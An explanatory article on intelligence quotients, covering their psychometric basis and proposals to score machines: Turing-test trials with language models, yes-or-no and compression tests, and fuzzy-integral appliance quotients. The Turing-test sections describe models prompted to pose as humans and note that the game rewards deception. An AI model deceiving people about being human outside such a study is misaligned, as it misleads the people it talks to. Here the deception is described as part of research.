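# Intelligence quotients for machines: how artificial agents are scored on a graded scale, and what the scores mean

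## What is an intelligence quotient?

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a score on a test of mental ability that shows how a person performed relative to a reference population. Test publishers today set the population's average at 100 and scale the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Psychologists use the scores to diagnose intellectual disability, advise on school placement and study how mental abilities relate to one another. Since the early 1990s, engineers and computer scientists have proposed similar scores for machines, from household appliances to language models, though some of these proposals use only the name and not the scale.

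### The original ratio

In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon published a test for identifying schoolchildren with intellectual disabilities. Its result was a mental age, the age at which an average child performs as well as the child being tested. Lewis Terman of Stanford University published an American revision in 1916. He grouped the tests by age, with six tests in most of the childhood groups, and each test passed added two months to the child's mental age. A child who passed every test through the six-year group, then five tests at seven, three at eight, two at nine and one at ten, had a mental age of seven years and ten months.

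Mental age alone is hard to interpret, because a delay of one year means much more at three than at ten. The German psychologist William Stern therefore proposed, in 1912, dividing mental age by chronological age. Stern, in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence*, wrote the normal value as 1, while American psychologists multiplied by 100:

IQ = 100 × mental age / chronological age

A ten-year-old with a mental age of 12 scores 120. A one-year lag gives a three-year-old a score of 67 and a ten-year-old a score of 90, which matches the intuition that the younger child is further from normal.

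The ratio doesn't work for adults. Performance on these tests nearly stops improving in the middle or late teens, but chronological age keeps rising. Someone who reaches a mental age of 16 and stays there would score 100 at 16, 50 at 32 and 25 at 64 without having lost any ability. Terman therefore treated everyone over 16 as exactly 16, so that a 60-year-old with a mental age of 12 gets 12/16, or 75. This sets a limit on the denominator, but the numerator is still a problem. If average performance hardly changes after 16, there is no age at which the average person performs at a "mental age" of 22, so the figure only records extra points.

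### The modern deviation score

David Wechsler, an American psychologist, built the first intelligence scale specifically for adults and described it in *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1939). Wechsler's scoring method, which all the major tests now use, compares people with others of about their own age and leaves mental age out of it:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − population mean) / standard deviation

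The raw score is the number of points earned on the test, and the standard deviation measures how widely the population's raw scores spread around their mean. Take a raw score of 60 in a population with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. The person is 10 points above the mean, which is 1.25 standard deviations, and 100 + 15 × 1.25 comes to 118.75, or about 119. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, roughly 89 percent of the population did worse. (Publishers usually force the scores onto that curve, by converting each person's rank in the population into the corresponding point on it. The formula gives the same answer when the raw scores are bell-shaped to begin with.)

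This calculation no longer divides one age by another, though the name "quotient" has remained. The score of 119 depends on the population as much as on the person. If the same 60 points were compared with the results of a group of university students with a mean of 62 and a standard deviation of 8, the score would drop to 96, even though the person's answers hadn't changed. The computer scientist David Gamez writes in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* that an IQ comes from a population and does not correspond to a property of a particular individual.

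The norm population is the group whose results determine what a score means. For the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), released in 2024, the norm sample was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, as Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) report in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*. It had 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that, and it closely matched the US census on sex, ethnicity, education and region. Even a sample this carefully chosen includes few people with extreme scores. On a normal curve about one person in 740 scores above 145, so a band of 180 people most likely contains nobody at that level. Scores that high depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and psychologists treat reports of IQs far above 160 with suspicion.

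Norms also become outdated. Through most of the twentieth century, each generation of Americans answered more questions correctly than the last, a gain of about three IQ points per decade known as the Flynn effect. At that pace, someone tested in 2023 against the previous edition's norms, which date from 2007 and 2008, would score about five points too high. Winter and colleagues found a much smaller drift of 1.2 points per decade among 186 people who had taken both editions, which would make the error about two points. The difference matters in American courts because the Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, and an IQ around 70 is part of the diagnosis.

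Because a score depends on the norm population, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, says that test makers should describe that population clearly. It also says the population should include the kind of people with whom users will ordinarily want to compare a test taker. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of course notes, summarizes the requirement as recency, representativeness and relevance.

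### What makes a score mean something

Psychologists have a working vocabulary for judging test scores, and five of its terms matter for machines too.

A construct is the unobserved property that a test's makers want to measure. Nobody can see reasoning ability directly, so the WAIS-5 samples it with tasks such as Matrix Reasoning, in which the test taker picks the piece that completes a visual pattern. A test can capture too little of its construct, as when an anxiety questionnaire covers only physical symptoms. It can also measure something outside the construct, as when a mathematics test is so wordy that pupils still learning English lose marks because they have trouble reading the questions.

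Reliability is the degree to which a repeated measurement gives the same score. When 201 people took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in relative standing. Winter and colleagues give the test's overall reliability as 0.97, which implies a typical measurement error of 15 × √(1 − 0.97), or about 2.6 points. A reported score of 119 is therefore better read as a range of roughly 114 to 124.

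Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning given to a score. It applies to a particular interpretation and use of scores, not to a test in general. For example, evidence that a mathematics test puts pupils into the right course does not justify using the same scores to judge their teachers. A test can be extremely reliable and still support none of the conclusions people draw from it. Psychologists have argued about the concept for decades, and Bandalos (2018) notes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition is universally accepted. The definition here is close to the one in the professional standards.

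The general factor, or *g*, is the statistical dimension that accounts for positive correlations among scores on different mental tests. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones, and inferred a common ability behind them. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) more cautiously describes *g* as a consequence of the positive correlations, which leaves open what produces them. On either reading, researchers find *g* by looking at how scores vary across many test takers, and cannot find it in a single person's results. Whether a population of machines has a general factor is therefore a separate empirical question.

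Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. French adults appeared to do worse on the Wechsler scale in 2009 than in 1999, but Andrzejewski and colleagues describe a re-analysis that traced the decline to particular questions working differently in the two cohorts. Without invariance, comparing scores across populations may not show whether ability is equal or different.

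This condition is easy to violate even among humans. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* followed a group of Scots born in 1936 and checked whether 13 cognitive tests kept the same relationship to *g* as the group aged. The relationship changed, although the tests most closely tied to *g* at one age remained so at the others. If a few years of ageing can change how tests relate to ability, it would be surprising if the relationship carried over to a system with no childhood, schooling or body.

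### Why 140 is not twice 70

Some numbers carry more information than others, and it is easy to read too much into them. In the 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four types, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* explains with examples.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Numbers on players' shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Hardness of minerals |
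| Interval | Order and equal distances | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal distances and a true zero | Length, temperature in Kelvin |

Statements such as "twice as much" need a ratio scale. *Introductory Statistics* explains that a person who scores 30 on a test has twice as much of the measured attribute as a person who scores 15 only if a score of zero means none of it. An IQ of zero means a score 6.67 standard deviations below the average, not an absence of intelligence. It falls there only because publishers chose 100 for the mean and 15 for the standard deviation.

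The ratio between two IQ scores is meaningless because it depends on the constants chosen for the scale. An IQ of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and an IQ of 140 is about 2.67 above it. On a scale with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 300 and 767, so the second score would be more than two and a half times the first instead of twice. Under the older definition, based on the ratio of mental age to actual age, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 140 did have twice the mental age of a ten-year-old with an IQ of 70, but that did not mean twice the ability.

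It is doubtful that IQ is even an interval scale. Stevens's classification lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include modern IQs, as interval with a question mark. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal in standard deviations, but the first passes about 34 percent of the population and the second about 2 percent. No independent measure exists to show that the two steps represent equal gains in reasoning. Stern had already raised the same objection to mental age, arguing that it is meaningless to ask whether children progress more between six and seven than between ten and eleven.

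Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme as a guide to data analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its modern users have never answered the classical criticisms of it. Their argument is mainly about which statistics an analyst may compute. Even if they are right, IQ has no true zero, and it is still safest to read an IQ as a rank within a population.

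### What psychologists accept and dispute

Psychologists broadly agree that scores on different mental tests correlate positively, that the better IQ tests are highly reliable, and that the scores predict some things outside the testing room, above all success in education. These outside achievements matter because they provide an independent check on the tests. Gamez argues that if a person with top grades and groundbreaking physics papers got a low score, people would blame the test.

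Researchers disagree about what IQ scores measure. Some take *g* to be a real common ability, and others take it to be a summary of many overlapping ones. Critics also object that the tests leave out creativity, social skill and practical judgment. Stern, who invented the quotient, thought his American colleagues overrated it. He held that a score was better at ruling out a school or profession for someone than at predicting how that person would do in one. Psychologists still argue over how fairly the tests treat people from different cultures, what heritability estimates mean, and whether the Flynn effect reflects any real growth in intelligence. American eugenicists misused test results to press for compulsory sterilisation laws, under which states sterilised more than 60,000 people.

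### Three choices for a machine quotient

Anyone designing a similar score for machines has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, and which group to compare the result with. Human testing has workable answers to all three questions because people are so similar.

Choosing the tasks is difficult even for animals. Gamez imagines a test to compare humans with pigeons. Arithmetic and spatial puzzles might suit both, but pigeons navigate better than people do, and it is unclear whether navigation should count. If the test adds a speciality for each new species, it becomes an ad hoc collection of tasks in which every animal does well at its own part. The same problem arises for machines, which differ from one another at least as much as species do.

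The weight given to each task can decide which machine ranks higher. Suppose machine A scores 90 on arithmetic and 40 on navigation, while machine B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 70 to 65. If arithmetic counts three times as much as navigation, A leads by 77.5 to 65. Human tests also require choosing weights. Terman made a test passed in the twelve-year group worth three months of mental age and one in the "superior adult" group worth six, and conceded that the values were in a sense arbitrary. The choice matters less for people because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at the others, so most reasonable weightings produce similar rankings, but a designer of machine tests cannot assume that machines' abilities are related in this way.

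The total is then converted to a quotient by comparing it with the scores of a group. Machine B's total of 70, calculated with equal weights, becomes an IQ-style score of 130 if the group has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, but 85 if the mean is 80 and the standard deviation is still 10. For a person, the natural group is other people of about the same age. A machine could be compared with adult humans, other machines of its type or every machine on sale that year. A norm sample of machines would go out of date much faster than one of people.

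## What does a pass-or-fail test such as Turing's leave out?

The best-known test of machine intelligence is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Whoever runs it doesn't have to choose tasks, weights or a norm sample, because an interrogator makes up the questions and decides how much each answer matters, and the machine is compared only with a human. People usually report the outcome as a pass or a fail, although the game produces a rate.

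### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them written questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The test therefore compares two error rates. If interrogators confuse the man and the woman in 40 percent of games, a machine does well when they also decide wrongly in about 40 percent of its games.

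Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. Later readers turned it into a pass mark anyway, so that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of its judges. On this basis, the University of Reading announced in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, after it fooled 33 percent of its judges. But the rate of correct identifications is already a graded measure, since interrogators might be right 95 percent of the time against one machine and 80 percent against another. Turing himself mentioned using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right.

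### Language models in the game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the most careful trial so far, with results first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a program for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each.

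Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background information. In the persona prompt, they also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the minimal prompt. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the program for the human, so random guessing would produce a rate of 50 percent.

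| Program and prompt | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a program as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona prompt, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real person. With the minimal prompt, both models failed among the undergraduates, but their overall win rates of 36 and 38 percent would clear the 30 percent mark that readers took from Turing's forecast. The same results can therefore count as a pass or a failure, depending on the threshold.

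The result has held up in text. In a second trial, Jones and Bergen extended the conversations to 15 minutes and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Among 205 people, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and expected the model to fail, because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data. Judges made 17 correct identifications and 16 wrong ones, and were undecided in 3 games. They summarized this with an identification ratio:

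(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided) = (17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03

The ratio runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Because the sample was only 36 games, the 95 percent interval around 0.03 is wide, from about −0.30 to 0.36, and a ratio of 0.36 would mean that judges were right about two times in three. If a machine passes whenever a study finds no significant difference from chance, a small study makes passing easier. Jones and Bergen reduced this problem by including ELIZA, which their interrogators detected, but the Finnish trial had no such control.

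Speech was still harder to imitate in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73 percent of recorded dialogues correctly.

### Indistinguishable to whom?

A pass depends on the judge as well as the machine. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's trial. The human interrogators had correctly identified the machine about 55 percent of the time. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 did so 78 percent of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, 89 percent. The automated judges were newer than the models they judged and may have been trained on text from them, which could have helped. Still, the conversations contained signs of a machine that most people missed.

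In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested how well more than 3,800 human judges could tell a model's answers from a person's. Each judge read a short story about something like irony or deception, then two answers, one from a person and one from a model, and had to pick out either the human answer or the machine's. The judges were scored by sensitivity, written *d′*, which is 0 for a judge who is guessing and grows as the judge gets better at telling the two sources apart. Unlike the percentage of correct choices, *d′* separates this skill from a habit such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

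A pass-or-fail result can hide how close a machine came to passing. When people tried to pick out the human answer, their sensitivity was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. Both values are significantly above zero, so on a pass-or-fail reading both models failed, even though GPT-5 came much closer. GPT-5 was also a far better judge than people were, with a sensitivity of 2.01 on the same task. The task used single written answers rather than conversations, so these numbers can't be carried over to Turing's game.

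### What a pass measures

The main objection to the test is that it measures resemblance to people rather than intelligence. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36 to 73 percent with the persona prompt, but using slang doesn't make a model better at reasoning. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it can write working software and ELIZA can only rearrange a user's words. It is hard to see how a measure of intelligence could rate those two programs equally. In psychological testing, the quality a test is meant to measure is called the construct, and much of what affects the win rate lies outside it.

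The interrogators' behavior supports the same conclusion. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some of their most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a program that passes has to seem more human than about half of the real people it competes with. This is a good argument that the models are convincing, but it doesn't connect being convincing with being intelligent. A program can even beat real people by matching judges' expectations of a human better than the people do. A machine is indistinguishable from a person only if its answers follow the same probabilities as a person's, but to win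 it only needs answers that fit the judge's expectations better. The computer scientist Matthew Mahoney had drawn this distinction formally in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999).

The test also rewards deception. In 19 percent of games, interrogators asked witnesses directly whether they were human. A machine that answers truthfully loses at once, while the human witness only has to be honest. In Turing's original game the man had to lie too, which made the contest more even.

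Turing's test also has no way to score ability above human level. One of his sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that replied correctly in a millisecond would give itself away, so greater ability can lower its chance of passing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the game a test of humanity and object that it cannot place machines and humans on one scale. A pass-or-fail result also doesn't rank machines that get the same result. Among the undergraduates, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt both failed, and LLaMa and GPT-4.5 with the persona both passed. Their win rates do rank them, but only by how persuasive they were.

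Turing anticipated part of this problem. He called it a "very strong" objection that machines might think in a way very different from people, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. On this view, passing is evidence of thinking, but failing does not show that a machine cannot think, so the test is a poor way to measure machines that fail.

### The advantage of not defining intelligence

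The best argument for the test is that nobody has to define intelligence before using it. Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and that settling it from the ordinary use of words would amount to an opinion poll. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992) defended the same approach. He argued that people recognize intelligence in one another without a definition, so they have no basis for denying that a machine is intelligent once they can't tell it from a person. Rapaport (2026) accepts that language models may not be intelligent, but agrees with Turing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a system to have it.

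Sanghi and Dowe (2003) point out that giving an IQ test takes little more than a list of questions with known answers, whereas a live interrogator can follow up on a suspicious reply. This makes it harder to prepare a program for Turing's test in advance.

Harnad's argument is weaker now that detectors can tell a machine from a person when people can't. Punctuation was one of the features that gave GPT-5 away in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, but it would be odd to deny that a machine is intelligent because of its punctuation. So some differences must matter and others not, and deciding which ones matter requires at least a rough idea of what intelligence is. The argument also covers only the claim that a machine is as intelligent as a person. Anyone who wants to know whether one machine is more intelligent than another has to say what they mean by intelligence.

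### Counting yes-or-no answers

In 1997 the Canadian researcher Chris McKinstry proposed the minimum intelligent signal test as a graded replacement for Turing's test. *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)* (Łupkowski and Jurowska, 2019) quotes his complaint that Turing's "all-or-nothing" test is useless for measuring systems that are still emerging. McKinstry allowed only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Napoleon dead?" and "Is wood harder than diamond?", so that a program couldn't give evasive answers.

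The tester collects yes-or-no questions that people can answer, about half of them with the answer yes, and records the human answers. The program gets the questions in random order. A judge or a script marks each response as consistent or inconsistent with human intelligence, and the score is the percentage marked consistent. From 2000 to 2005, McKinstry gathered questions from internet users for this purpose.

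Guessing gives 50 percent on average, so the signal is how far a program scores above that. A longer test can detect a smaller signal. On 50 questions, a program that guesses will get 60 percent or more about one time in ten. On 1,000 questions, a score of 60 percent is more than six standard deviations above chance, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. A long test can therefore detect a small amount of common knowledge in a program that would fail Turing's game immediately.

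Łupkowski and Jurowska tested whether judges still disagree when the conversation is removed. When 137 people answered 50 of McKinstry's questions, their agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Another 126 people rated ready-made answers that they believed came from a computer program, and their agreement was only 0.05. One rater objected to the answer that Napoleon is dead, because a roommate's cat was also called Napoleon. Part of the gap is probably due to the format, since the raters had five options and the people answering the questions had two. A script that compares the program's answers with the recorded human ones avoids disagreement between raters.

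The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. McKinstry admired questions that supposedly require human experience, such as how suitable "Flugly" would be as a name for a film star or a teddy bear. The computer scientist Peter Turney wrote a program that rated such names by how often words occur together in web pages. It gave Flugly 1 out of 10 for the film star and 10 out of 10 for the bear, much as a person might. The test also has the same ceiling as Turing's, because a machine that knows far more than an adult can't show it by answering questions that nearly every adult can answer.

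### Adding a compression task

In *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, Dowe and Hajek (1997) propose requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject as well as pass Turing's test. This requirement answers a well-known objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A table of the sums of all pairs of five-digit numbers needs 8.1 billion entries, while a program that adds takes a few lines. Both give the same answers for five-digit numbers, but only the program contains the rule for addition, so it also works for six-digit numbers.

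The idea comes from minimum message length, a theory of learning. In this theory, a description of data consists of a rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained, and the best rule makes the whole description shortest. For the sequence 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, the rule "start with 3, then keep doubling and subtracting one" can replace a list of any length. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo explain that the compression exercises aim to measure inductive inference, the ability to find general rules in particular cases.

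A test that requires compression as a condition for passing still gives a yes or a no, but the length of the compressed text in bits can also serve as a score. Mahoney proposed dropping the conversation and ranking programs by how far they compress a standard body of text. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because it needs one bit for a symbol it gave a probability of 1/2 and four bits for one it gave 1/16. This method needs no judge and has no ceiling at human level, although every text has a limit to how far it can be compressed. Later researchers built mathematical definitions of intelligence on related ideas.

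### Order, distance and trend

A graded score lets people rank two machines that both fail the test, see how far apart they are and follow progress from year to year. But treating a difference in score as an equal difference in intelligence needs a separate justification. If one program compresses a text to 250,000 bytes and another to 200,000, the second file is 20 percent smaller, since file size has a true zero, but that doesn't show that the second program is 20 percent more intelligent. Sensitivity looks more like an IQ because its unit is also a standard deviation, but that standard deviation measures how much a judge's impressions vary, not how much ability varies across a population.

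Even the ranking of the machines can depend on how much weight each ability gets, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and navigation. In a yes-or-no test, the mix of questions sets those weights. Turing could leave that mix to the interrogator, but the designer of a scale has to choose the weights and defend them.

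## How did engineers first define a machine intelligence quotient?

Engineers first took up this problem for household appliances. From about 1990, Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the phrase "machine intelligence quotient" (MIQ) for washing machines, cameras and other products improved by fuzzy logic. Kaynak (2014), in *Intelligent Systems*, credits Zadeh with coining the term and defines an intelligent system as one with a high MIQ. Zadeh gave no formula for MIQ, so this definition doesn't help anyone decide which systems qualify.

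Fuzzy logic, which Zadeh had also introduced, allows a statement to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. An ordinary controller might treat every load above five kilograms as heavy and every other load as light. A fuzzy controller can treat a load of four and a half kilograms as heavy to the degree 0.7 and choose a wash between the light and heavy settings. This leaves the owner less to adjust, and Zadeh wanted a number to measure this kind of improvement.

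### A number set by committee

In *Lotfi Visions Part 1*, a 1990s interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Zadeh suggested that a standards committee could examine products and agree on criteria, since intelligence has several dimensions. He expected *Consumer Reports* to print an "MIQ" column in its reviews of washing machines. The interviewer was doubtful and asked where a machine's quotient would come from, since a human IQ is based on statistics about how people perform. The interviewer also suggested that advertisers would love to announce a washing machine with an MIQ of 190. Zadeh answered that he had registered MIQ as a trademark and hoped to make some money from it.

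A committee can decide which features count, but that doesn't fully answer the interviewer's first question, because a score of 190 means nothing until someone says which machines score 100. *Taking the MIQ to new levels* (2013), by the science humor organization Improbable Research, noted that the industry still had no standard MIQ test and invited readers to suggest a machine that could stand for 100.

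Zadeh also told the magazine that MIQ was "basically a measure of user-friendliness", which is different from intelligence. A program that proves theorems may be much harder to use than a lamp with one switch.

In 2000, the American standards agency NIST began holding annual workshops on metrics for intelligent systems. NIST's white paper on the goals of the first workshop, *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, separated performance from intelligence and proposed a vector, or list of numbers, for each instead of a single total.

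By the 2002 workshop, Zadeh himself had become doubtful. His paper *In Quest of Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems* argued that existing methods couldn't fully solve the problem. He thought intelligence was a matter of degree, which definitions written in ordinary true-or-false logic can't capture. He expected a richer language built on fuzzy logic to help, but he didn't offer a metric.

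### From features to constructs

In 1998 the engineer Zeungnam Bien and his colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology published two ways of calculating MIQ as a number and applied their procedure to a washing machine, in a study sponsored by the manufacturer LG. *An Empirical Study for Intelligence Level Measurement of Smart Home Appliances* (Kwon, Kim and Lee, 2007) describes both definitions. One was a weighted sum of twelve internal characteristics of the machine, including autonomy, learning, fault detection and robustness. The other measured how closely the machine's performance without human intervention resembled a person's.

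In *Machine intelligence quotient*, Bien, Bang and colleagues (2002) looked for what engineering products that people already called intelligent had in common. They found four groups of features, which they called "constructs", a term psychologists use differently.

| Construct | Variables |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Self-calibration, self-diagnosis, fault tolerance |
| Human-machine interaction | Humanlike understanding and communication, emergence of emotion, ergonomic design |
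| Control of complicated dynamics | Adaptation, motion planning, nonlinearity, unconventional models |
| Bio-inspired behavior | Biologically motivated behavior, cognitive methods, neuroscience |

This starting point is convenient but somewhat circular. If manufacturers call products with a certain feature intelligent, that feature may enter the definition, and products that have it then score as more intelligent. Several variables also describe how engineers built a machine, but a controller with an unconventional model doesn't necessarily work better than one with a conventional model.

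Bien and colleagues then proposed two typical models of an intelligent machine, each set in a space of three constructs. In two example applications, they turned the ratings into a single number using the Choquet and Sugeno integrals, two formulas from fuzzy mathematics.

### How a fuzzy integral combines ratings

A weighted average gives each criterion a fixed weight, whatever the other ratings are. This works poorly when two criteria are worth more together than apart. For example, an autonomous machine that can't adapt may be close to useless. A fuzzy integral instead assigns an importance to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion alone. The importance of no criteria is 0, the importance of all of them together is 1, and adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's importance.

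To calculate the Choquet integral, arrange the ratings from highest to lowest as h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. Let Aᵢ be the group made up of the i highest-rated criteria, and let g(Aᵢ) be its importance. Then:

Choquet = (h₁ − h₂) × g(A₁) + (h₂ − h₃) × g(A₂) + … + hₙ × g(Aₙ)

Suppose a machine has ratings of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.4 for adaptability. Autonomy alone has an importance of 0.5, and the two together have an importance of 1. Both ratings reach 0.4, so the first 0.4 counts in full. Only autonomy covers the stretch from 0.4 to 0.8, so that part counts by half:

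0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6

An ordinary average of 0.8 and 0.4 would also be 0.6. The results differ if a panel decides that each criterion alone is worth only 0.3, while the pair is still worth 1. The machine then gets 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4, or 0.52, while a machine rated 0.6 on both criteria still gets 0.6. The integral can therefore give a balanced machine a higher score than an uneven one with the same average.

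The method requires many judgments. With four constructs, a panel has to set the importance of 14 groups, because the formula fixes only the values for the empty group and the full one. For all 13 variables in the table, the panel would have to set 8,190 values.

The Sugeno integral uses the same ordering but compares numbers instead of adding or multiplying them. For each group it takes the smaller of hᵢ and g(Aᵢ), and the result is the largest of these values. In the first example, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.5, and the smaller of 0.4 and 1 is 0.4, so the result is 0.5. If autonomy improves from 0.8 to a perfect 1, the Sugeno result stays at 0.5 while the Choquet result rises to 0.7.

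According to Kwon and colleagues, Bien's group recommended the Sugeno integral for subjective ratings of systems that must be reliable, such as rescue and medical robots, and the Choquet integral for objective ratings of overall performance. The same ratings can therefore give a machine a different MIQ depending on which integral is used.

### A washing machine that scored 61.5

Kwon and colleagues used both integrals on an LG drum washing machine that could connect to a home network. Their own four components were control and decision, human-machine interface, self-sensing, and knowledge and learning. They set the weights with the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire in more than one round. Fourteen academics and industry practitioners answered the first round, and ten of them answered the second. The experts rated the four components almost equally important, so each got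 a weight of 0.25.

The machine first had to pass a check of basic functions, such as starting, stopping and sensing temperature. The researchers then answered yes or no to 28 questions about advanced functions and added up the weights of the functions the machine had.

| Component | Functions present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control and decision | 3 of 7 | 0.48 |
| Human-machine interface | 2 of 5 | 0.35 |
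| Self-sensing | 1 of 7 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge and learning | 0 of 9 | 0 |

The Sugeno integral of these four scores is 0.35 and the Choquet integral is 0.2475. Kwon and colleagues multiplied both by 200 so that the results would look like human IQs, which gave 70 and 49.5. They then took an average that gives more weight to the larger value and reported an intelligence quotient of 61.5.

The scale resembles an IQ only superficially. A score of 100 is half the maximum, and Kwon and colleagues had no norm population of washing machines to compare theirs with.

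They had also chosen fuzzy integrals because they considered simple addition unsuitable for such different qualities. But they set the importance of each group by adding up the weights of its members, which reduces the Choquet integral to a weighted average. The result for that half of the calculation, 0.2475, is the plain mean of the four scores.

The weights also have some odd effects. A touchscreen accounts for 0.32 of the interface component because it has a single question, while remote control and speech have two each. If LG added a touchscreen and changed nothing else, the machine's quotient would rise from 61.5 to about 84. If LG instead made the machine store patterns of use, patterns of faults and each user's habits, the quotient would rise to only about 69, though few people would call the touchscreen the more intelligent addition.

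### Search engines against six-year-olds

Other researchers kept the name MIQ but changed its meaning. Ozkul and Genc (2011) adopted a version by Park, Kim and Lim that credits a machine with the work it takes over from a human operator. Iantovics (2021), in *Black-Box-Based Mathematical Modelling of Machine Intelligence Measuring*, scored groups of cooperating agents. Feng Liu and Yong Shi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tried to put machines and people on the same scale.

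Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, divided intelligence into acquiring, mastering, creating and expressing knowledge. They set 15 subtests and asked 20 psychologists to weight them by the Delphi method. The score is a weighted sum:

IQ = F₁W₁ + F₂W₂ + … + F₁₅W₁₅

Each F is a subtest score from 0 to 100, and the weights W add up to 1. Acquiring and expressing knowledge each counted for 10 percent of the total, and those subtests checked whether the test taker could handle "1+1=?" as text, sound and pictures. Mastery counted for 20 percent, with questions on general knowledge, translation, arithmetic and putting things in order. The remaining 60 percent was for what Liu and Shi called innovation, which included analogies, telling a story about a rainbow and a panda, and finding the odd one out among a snake, a tree,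 a tiger, a dog and a rabbit.

In 2014 they tested 50 search engines and 150 people, 50 from each of three age groups. A search engine got credit only if the correct answer appeared in its first result within three minutes. The 18-year-olds scored 97, the 12-year-olds 84.5 and the six-year-olds 55.5. Google had the highest score among the search engines, 26.5, and 19 of them scored 6, for accepting a typed sum and answering in text.

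Every search engine scored zero on all five innovation subtests, so 60 percent of the scale didn't distinguish one machine from another. The 18-year-olds scored only three points below the maximum, which left little room to measure anything more capable. Current language models can write the story about the panda and solve the other puzzles, so they would score near the top and the test couldn't rank them.

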